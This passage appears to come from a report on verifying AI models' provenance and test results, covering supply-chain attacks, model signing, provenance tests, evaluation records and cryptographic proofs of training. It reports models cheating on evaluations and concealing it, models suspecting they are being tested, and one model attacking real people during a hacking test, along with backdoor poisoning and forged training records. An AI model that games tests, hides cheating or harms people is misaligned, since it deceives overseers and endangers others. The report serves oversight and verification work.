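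The framework suits software better than models. A software user can sometimes repeat a build and check that the result is identical, but repeating a frontier training run would cost about as much as the original. A later section covers cryptographic proofs of training. SLSA also requires only a best effort to list a build's dependencies, so a record could omit data that staff added halfway through a run. In September 2025, CoSAI still described signed build records as a future feature of OpenSSF's model-signing software.

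### Malware with a valid build record

On 11 May 2026, attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) reports that they compromised 84 package files and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral. The attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow, poisoned a cache that the builds used, and took a login token from the build machine's memory. They used this token to sign their malware through Sigstore. Short-lived credentials did not help, because the attackers were on the machine while the token was valid.

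The SANS Internet Storm Center calls this the first documented attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in which malware carried a valid SLSA level 3 record. The SLSA project replies that the records were cryptographically valid but that the build platform did not meet level 3. The attackers exploited a shared cache and an exposed token, both of which level 3 is meant to rule out. This defence of the standard is reasonable, but it does little to help users, who could not have told from the record that the platform fell short. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, points out that such a record confirms which pipeline made a package, but not whether the pipeline worked as intended.

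Doyle's *OpenAI rotates certificates after TanStack supply chain attack hits employee devices* (2026) reports that the attack compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone accessed user data or altered its software, but it still replaced its security certificates and told Mac users to update their apps. Mistral's users were partly lucky, because a mistake by the attackers stopped the password-stealing code in Mistral's packages from working.

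Signatures and build records would have made more difference in some earlier attacks. The SLSA specification discusses the first two attacks in the table, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the third.

| Attack | Method | Would the measures have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Codecov | Used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to a download site | Yes, if users had checked: the file had not come from the expected build |
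| SolarWinds, 2020 | Added malicious code during each build | A signature alone would not; a hardened build platform would have made the attack harder |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2023–24 | Offered harmful programs as free AI models | Only if users had insisted on a publisher they already trusted |
| TanStack, 2026 | Signed malware with a stolen token | Not as TanStack used them |

### Bills of materials

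An AI bill of materials lists a model's components in a form that a computer can search. The invented developer's coding model might have this one:

| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | The final model, with the hashes of files 1 to 4 |
| Data | Code collection, version 2, hash beginning 48d3 |
| Software | Training library 3.2 |
| Licences | Base model: internal use; code collection: commercial use allowed |

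If someone discovers a flaw in version 3.2 of a training library, the developer can search its bills of materials for every model that used it. Such a list would have helped many companies when researchers found the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, a Java component. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Log4j was sometimes buried twelve layers deep in other software. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and its own framework to the safety rules that make the label credible. A bill can contain false entries even if it is signed.

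Omissions are a more common problem. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials with an automated tool for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69.

| Information | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
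| Training or related datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had some text in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholders. A company that only checked for empty fields would have missed this. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, however. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although describing intended use is one of the main purposes of the documentation it read. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect the results.

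Less popular models appear to have even poorer records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.9 million Hugging Face models and found that only 7.1 per cent listed training datasets. It also found that 29.6 per cent listed a base model, but this figure is harder to interpret because a model trained from scratch has no base model to list.

### Compressed copies

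Many people run compressed copies of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. The hypothetical model's 2 terabytes are too much for most computers, so volunteers might publish copies that store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which would reduce the size to roughly 500 gigabytes. The developer's signature would not cover these copies because their hashes would be different. Volunteers could sign their own copies, but a dishonest volunteer could just as easily sign one with a backdoor.

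A careful user could compress the original in the same way and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether publishers record enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, 198 contained model files, and none included all the information needed to recreate the file. For up to 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but details of the computer and software used for compression were missing. GGUF has no field for these details, which explains much of the result.

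Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they recreated one. After working out two missing settings, they matched seven of the eight bit for bit on one common type of processor and five on another. One setting lists how strongly to compress each part of the model. The other determines whether the processor rounds after both multiplying and adding or only after adding, which can slightly change the stored weights. Using the same rounding method on both types of processor made their copies identical in the main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality.

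Publishers could therefore close much of this gap by recording the software version and a few settings, and by supplying the calibration data they used. A matching hash would still show only that the volunteer had compressed the model honestly, and any backdoor in the original weights may also be present in the compressed copy.

Fine-tuning also gives a model new hashes, and repeating it takes more computation than repeating the compression. CoSAI proposes a chain of signatures, where whoever modifies a model signs the new version together with a reference to its signed parent. This works only if people are willing to name the parent.

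### Identifying a model's parent without records

Suppose a start-up sells access to a coding model that it claims to have trained from scratch, but another developer suspects that it is a fine-tuned copy of its own model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this that requires only sending prompts to the models. The test works because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged.

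The developer sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated "control" models. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would complete in the same way. It then counts how often the first token of the suspect's answer matches each of the others. Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, the suspect matches the possible parent 480 times and the closest control 310 times. A standard test for comparing two proportions divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect:

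z = (0.48 − 0.31) / √(2 × 0.395 × 0.605 / 1,000) ≈ 7.8

Here 0.395 is the average of the two match rates, and 0.605 is 1 minus that average. A z of 7.8 would almost never occur by chance. If the suspect had matched the parent only 320 times, z would be about 0.5, which is no evidence of a relationship. The suspect must match the parent significantly more often than it matches each control, and the test uses stricter thresholds when there are more controls. This keeps the risk of a false result from an unlucky choice of prompts to 5 per cent or less.

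That 5 per cent does not cover the possibility that two independent models really are alike, for example because both learned from the same medical texts. Nikolić and colleagues measured overall error rates on two collections totalling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. On the larger collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of real relationships found from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities between unrelated models.

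The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the reports on the larger collection were correct. Most models in that collection had a known parent, so a company that screened thousands of mostly unrelated models would probably get a higher share of false accusations, for the same reason that most security alerts are false. The test is more reliable when it checks a specific suspected parent, as in the start-up's case, where nearly all positive results were correct.

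*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for lacking a guaranteed limit on their errors. Its method returns a set of likely relatives instead of a single parent. In one experiment with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the sets had 96 per cent coverage and averaged 2.1 models. Both teams tested models with at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, but a start-up that had copied a model would have good reason to try. A positive result is grounds for demanding the start-up's training records, but it is weak proof on its own.

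### Who signs, and who checks

The chipmaker NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Since March 2025 it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer this. Google's Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype. Hugging Face has long let people sign their uploads, but few did when Chaudhuri and colleagues looked in 2024. There appears to be no published figure for the share of public models that are signed, so progress since then is hard to judge.

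Signatures are also useless unless someone checks them. OpenSSF recommends checking them when someone uploads a model to a hub, when a company deploys it and when a developer uses it to build another model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that checks at deployment are still largely manual. Kliukovkin studied KServe, widely used open-source software for running models on many computers. When KServe fetches a model from ordinary cloud storage or Hugging Face, it loads the files without checking them. If an intruder had swapped file 3 on the storage server, KServe would run the doctored model even though the developer had published a correct signature.

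Models can be checked with little delay if the hashes are computed during the download. In Kliukovkin's measurements, this added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas computing them afterwards added up to 53 per cent. Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed adding the faster check to KServe, along with an option to reject any model without an approved signature. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

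## Recording evidence from testing

A customer who has checked the signature on the invented developer's model knows that its four files are the ones the safety team tested, but not whether the test was good or whether 3 successes in 260 attempts is the right count. To check that, an outsider needs an evaluation record, which contains the exact model and set-up, the transcript of every attempt, the scoring rules and any changes the team made afterwards.

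### A record for the 300 attempts

For the invented test, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Final model, file hashes beginning 7d10, 9c41, b2e8 and 05fa |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on, output filter off |
| Prompts | Set 4: 30 ways of disguising a request for malicious software, each in 10 wordings |
| Tools | A sandbox for running code, no internet |
| Limits | One conversation per attempt, up to 20,000 tokens |
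| Scoring | Success if the model writes code that does what the prompt asked; an AI grader scores, a person checks every success |
| Attempts | 300, on 14 and 15 May |
| First count | 9 successes in 300 |
| Changes after scoring | 17 May: new rule discards attempts in which the sandbox crashed |
| Discarded | 40 attempts, 6 of them successes |
| Final count | 3 successes in 260 |
| Transcripts | All 300, with their hashes |

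This record would settle most of the dispute with the former employee. The team added the rule about crashes two days after seeing the scores. The rule makes sense if the sandbox crashed before the model replied. But in six cases the model had already written working malicious software, and a later crash is no reason to ignore that result. The developer could have avoided the argument by sending an auditor a hash of the scoring rules before the test began.

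The record should identify the exact model version and safeguards tested, because testers often work with an early version, sometimes with safeguards off. METR (2026) based its September observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" elsewhere, so a reader can ask what changed before release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biology filter off to measure what someone could get by evading it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone defeats them.

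Limits on effort also belong in the record, because a tight limit can make a capable model look harmless. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite research in which hacking agents kept improving as their token allowance grew by orders of magnitude. For tests of agents, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) adds to the record the maximum number of steps, any sub-agents and the error messages the agent received.

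### What no successes in 300 attempts would prove

Suppose the test had gone better and none of the 300 attempts had succeeded. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

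If the true rate were higher than this, the team would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of a clean result. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 clean attempts. The same method gives bounds for the two disputed counts:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 of 260 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
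| 9 of 300 | 3.0% | 5.2% |

An attack success rate of 1 per cent matters when an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, and the invented team's were not, because it used 30 disguises in 10 wordings each. If each disguise works either in all ten wordings or in none, the team has in effect made only 30 attempts, and the upper bound after a clean test is 9.5 per cent. For cases in between, survey statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how closely outcomes within a group agree, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 5.3 per cent. An outsider can't estimate r from a clean test, because every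 outcome is the same, and so has to judge from the prompts how much they overlap.

Selective reporting does more damage. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent attempts without a failure. If the developer tests 20 such checkpoints and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes every attempt is about 63 per cent. The published figure would look the same as an honest one, so the record has to list every test the team started.

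Extra attempts cannot fix a weak set of prompts. If all 300 prompts are in English, the bound does not apply to requests in other languages. The NIST report AI 800-3 describes a statistical method for estimating "generalized accuracy", a model's expected score on the wider population of questions from which the test questions are drawn. NIST demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The method makes the uncertainty easier to state, but an attacker can choose a prompt unlike any in that population.

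### What reading the transcripts reveals

A score can also be wrong because the model cheated or the test was broken. In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different results from one set of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs:

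| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An automatic scorer that checked only the final answers would have produced the last figure without indicating a problem.

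*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI examined in its hacking tests tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are probably underestimates, because AISI used an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. Asking the models could not replace reading the transcripts, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Many also cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI has people review the transcripts of all the capability tests it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating inflated those results.

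Successful cheating can be much rarer. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old transcripts at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. On two public benchmarks, cheating accounted for at least 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of runs, depending on the method, which would barely change a score. On an internal hacking benchmark the figure was at least 4.8 per cent, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A developer could prevent this by fixing the scorer, but someone has to read the transcripts to find the problem.

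Transcripts also expose tests that are unfair to the model. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer requests under an airline's written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then examined the transcripts, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

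- nine had official answers that contradicted the policy
- eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions
- eight had database or grading errors.

Without those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The score is demanding because it measures how often a model succeeds at the same task in all five attempts. Another team had already found many of the same faults, which makes the result more convincing.

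Faults in the test setup have a similar effect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that agents met obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks on three benchmarks, though some of those agents might have failed anyway. For an ordinary product, an unfairly low score mostly costs the developer sales. In a test for dangerous abilities, it could lead a developer to release a model that seems to lack an ability only because a tool was missing.

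Reading every transcript is expensive, and AI readers make mistakes, as the outside investigators at OpenAI found. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They recommend comparing the AI reader's labels with human labels on transcripts that weren't used to develop its instructions. This is sensible, but it works less well for behaviour so rare that the sample may contain no examples. The invented developer has an easier job because people could read all 300 of its transcripts in 50 hours, at ten minutes each.

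### Models that suspect a test

Even perfect transcripts show only how a model behaves in tests, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit tried to measure the effect on behaviour with tools that read a model's internal state. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed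 the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that becomes more careful in tests needs the opposite correction from one that becomes more reckless.

Suspicion of testing could greatly weaken the evidence from the 300 attempts. Suppose none succeeded, but the model wrote in 288 of the transcripts (96 per cent) that it might be in a test. In the worst case, it refused in those 288 only because of that suspicion, and only 12 attempts reflect ordinary use. No successes in 12 attempts gives an upper bound of 22 per cent on the success rate. The true position is probably better than this worst case, since a model may have several reasons to refuse malicious requests. However, the model may also have suspected a test in the remaining 12 attempts without writing so.

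A harmful action in the record is still important evidence against a model that suspects a test, although a refusal by the same model is weaker evidence in its favour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against dismissing harmful actions on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real. It examines an AISI hacking test in July 2026 during which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

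If a model may suspect it is being tested, testers can repeat the test with some prompts rewritten to look like ordinary customer requests, and record both results. If the model refuses equally often, its suspicion probably matters little. This is getting harder to judge from the outside, though. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

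### From test results to a release decision

A test result does not by itself justify a release. A safety case is a structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The invented developer's might start like this:

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Main claim:** the released model will rarely give anyone working malicious software | The three claims below |
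| The model refuses nearly all such requests | The 300 attempts |
| The output filter blocks most of what gets through | A separate test in which the filter caught 90% |
| Staff will notice people who keep trying | A trial of account monitoring |

Laying out the argument makes its weak points easier to find. If 3 per cent of attempts succeed against the model and the filter misses 10 per cent of malicious code, the combined rate appears to be 0.3 per cent. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the filter works as well on the disguised requests that fooled the model as on others. If the same disguises also fool the filter, the combined rate could be close to 3 per cent. The developer can check this by running the code from the nine successful attempts through the filter, although nine examples would give only a rough answer.

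The developer also has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Suppose it set a limit of 2 per cent for the model without the filter. The model would pass if the 40 attempts were discarded (an observed rate of 1.2 per cent) and fail if they were included (3 per cent). The decision would depend on a rule the team wrote after seeing the results. If the developer had agreed to compare the limit with the upper bound instead, the model would have failed either way.

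Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much larger argument of this kind. It claims, among other things, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies) is very unlikely in the models it covers. Four supporting claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the models themselves, and tests of their behaviour. Individually, these claims are only that the danger is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would not all fail for the same reason. Test awareness could weaken at least two of them, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests. The report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

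A safety case makes it easier than an unstructured report does for a reader to see which claims lack evidence. Critics can reasonably say that a company will write its safety case to justify the release it wants, but an unstructured report has the same weakness.

### What developers publish

STREAM, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover much of what the invented record contains, including the exact model version, the active safeguards, the scoring method and the number of runs. They also cover what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The checklist does not require a developer to list discarded runs or keep transcripts, so a report could meet every criterion and still leave the dispute over the 40 attempts unresolved.

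In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on three models from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There are 23 criteria if alternatives, such as human and automated grading, are counted once. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions. Coverage also varied between tests in the same report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

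OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in a format where the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's makers recommend a format that requires finding every correct answer. When they later used it, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Because OpenAI's report omitted results in the recommended format, anyone who read only that report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology laboratories.

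Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so typical practice in 2025 was probably worse. Because all three appeared before STREAM, the comparison can't show whether developers have improved since. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project that collects published test results, finds that scores routinely lack the prompts, the model settings, the evaluator's identity and the files needed to repeat the test.

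Government guidance has come more slowly. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team tests, in which people try to make a model break its rules, and leaves problems specific to testing agents to other guides. STREAM does not cover red-team tests either. The 300 attempts are red-team tests, so the invented developer would have to adapt standards written for other kinds of test.

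Publishing transcripts is less common than publishing scores. Kirgis and colleagues note that some public leaderboards for coding agents now release transcripts, while companies launching a model generally ask the public to trust their results. They want transcripts to be released by default, with limits on access where necessary.

### Hazardous details and leaked answers

Developers have two good reasons not to publish the whole record. The nine successful transcripts would help an attacker, and transcripts from a biological test could do more harm. Publishing questions and answers also spoils a test for later models, which may learn them in training or look them up. In CAISI's old transcripts, GPT-5 solved three hacking challenges by finding solutions online, and o3 solved one that way. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has since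 launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, and that it will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

Different readers can receive different parts of the record. The invented developer might divide it as follows:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| The public | Set-up, scoring rules, all counts, one harmless example, and a hash of the full record |
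| Approved researchers | Most prompts, and transcripts with the dangerous code removed |
| An auditor or government institute | Everything, including the nine successful transcripts |

McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that the developer leave hazardous details out of its public report, give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single example question, with parts blacked out if necessary, would reveal much about a private test without spoiling it.

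Tiered access still leaves the public dependent on someone else's judgement. It also gives the developer a respectable excuse for hiding embarrassing results, so the developer alone should not decide what counts as hazardous. But because the totals reveal nothing dangerous, a developer can always publish that it made 300 attempts, discarded 40 and changed a rule on 17 May. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the record is the same.

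## Checking training and test claims with cryptography and secure hardware

A hash can confirm that nobody has edited a test record since the developer hashed it, but the developer could have invented the transcripts beforehand. It could also have trained the model on a dataset that it left out of the build record. An auditor with full access to the developer's systems could investigate both. Anyone else needs another way to confirm that a model came from the declared data or got the declared score, ideally without seeing the weights or the data.

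A verifier, meaning whoever checks the claim, can repeat part of the work, rely on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran, or check a mathematical proof that the computation was correct.

### Repeating part of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep enough information for someone else to repeat any stretch of training:

1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints. It also records the settings, the examples used at each step and their hashes.
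2. It encrypts this record for the verifier, then signs and dates it.
3. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starting with those between which the weights changed most.
4. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
5. It accepts the record if every difference is below a set tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it would round 100.4 down both times. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first would give 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models split each sum into thousands of parts, and different hardware combines the parts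 in different orders.

These tiny differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them for a small image-recognition model, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating one step gave a difference of 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave a difference of 0.96, even with the same starting weights and data order. The verifier therefore has to compare short stretches of training. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the difference to 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

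Forgers can exploit the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how someone with only a finished model and its dataset could produce a valid-looking record with much less computation than training requires. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack worked only with certain verifier settings, but presented others that needed less computation and did not depend on those settings. One fills the false history with changes so small that any error stays within the tolerance. Another makes only the largest changes genuine, because the verifier checks those. Fang and colleagues, including several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works. A developer hiding part of its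 data also has the finished model, so it could use the same attacks.

### Tying a model to its training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made false histories harder to write by computing the run's random seed from the data:

seed = hash(hash(d1), hash(d2), …, hash(dn), r)

Here d1 to dn are the training examples and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later replaces one document in part 5, the seed and the whole order change, and the saved checkpoints no longer match the training run. The developer also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches those documents.

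Choi and colleagues added a test based on memorisation. A model briefly does better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it has not. For an example d and a checkpoint, they define:

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

If the average loss on unseen examples is 3.2 and the loss on training data d is 3.0, the memorisation of d is 0.2. Memorisation should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and invented checkpoints lack these peaks. In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the checks detected records that joined two different runs, contained made-up checkpoints or listed data not used in training. Testing 1 per cent of the data took about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training itself, plus the computing needed to repeat any suspicious stretch of training.

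Undeclared extra data is harder to find because the verifier can't test memorisation of documents it doesn't know about. Repeating the affected stretch of training would reveal the addition, but the verifier would have to choose the right stretch. Suppose the invented developer saved a checkpoint every three days, dividing its 87-day run into 29 stretches, and secretly added text during one of them. A verifier who repeated three stretches at random would redo about a tenth of the training and have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the addition. A large addition may cause an unusual jump in the weights that shows where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can escape detection, including those that insert a backdoor. This gap is serious because Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

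The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because those results do not exist when the run starts. The verifier also has to see the training data and weights, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests avoiding this by running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier holds only hashes.

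### Repeating training bit for bit

A verifier that could reproduce each step exactly would need no tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact reproduction across three types of NVIDIA GPU for models with up to 117 million weights. They trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and gave the auditor a record of the rounding decisions to follow.

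*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that their company, Gensyn, trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software performs every addition in a fixed order and calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so an ordinary computer can repeat a step that originally ran on 48 GPUs and get exactly the same weights. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one machine would take too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

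Training was about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used much less text than the makers of a comparable open model, and its model scores worse. A company that keeps its data secret could not recruit volunteers and would have to pay an auditor for the computing. Repeating the training exactly also cannot identify poisoned documents in the declared data, because they give the same result each time.

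The speed penalty may not last. *CertiSum* (2026) describes low-precision training that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and often runs faster than training in BF16, a common 16-bit format. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. But as Donaghy and colleagues explain, a deterministic system only has to repeat its results on the same hardware and software, so an auditor with different chips could still get different weights.

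### Having a chip sign the test result

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a model without showing the auditor its weights or the developer the test questions. For the invented developer, the process would be:

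1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and a hash of the software.
2. The developer and auditor check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts its four model files for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the prompts and scoring program.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
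5. The chip signs a statement linking the score to those hashes, and the statement goes into a public log.

The developer could not then add a rule discarding 40 attempts, because a changed scoring program would have a different hash. When the model later serves customers from an enclave, each answer can include a statement that it came from the model with the tested hashes. This would also catch an honest mistake, such as releasing the wrong checkpoint. But the enclave can't verify work done outside it, such as a person's review of the nine successes.

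Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the 48-fold difference between the prototype and the GPU came from not using a GPU. The prototype produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, while the GPU produced 202. It answered 51 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although the set-ups differed in other ways.

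The researchers expect a version using GPU enclaves to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use. But in 2025 they found that these enclaves could not extend across several GPUs, and the hypothetical model's 2 terabytes would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The verifier has to trust the company that makes the chip, because anyone who obtains its signing keys can sign false statements. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the computer it was meant to protect against. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, would need an outsider to vouch for them, or the verifier would still have to trust the developer.

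Researchers have also broken enclaves repeatedly. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack published between 2021 and 2025:

- side channels, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use
- active attacks, in which the host computer interferes with the enclave as it runs
- memory aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory, so that an attacker can get around its protection.

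The signed statement identifies the chip's firmware and the enclave's software, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws, but not versions with flaws that only an attacker knows about. Running the same test on chips from several makers would make a score harder to fake. It would also increase the risk that the weights are stolen, because an attacker could take them by breaking any one of the enclaves.

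### Proving a computation without revealing the weights

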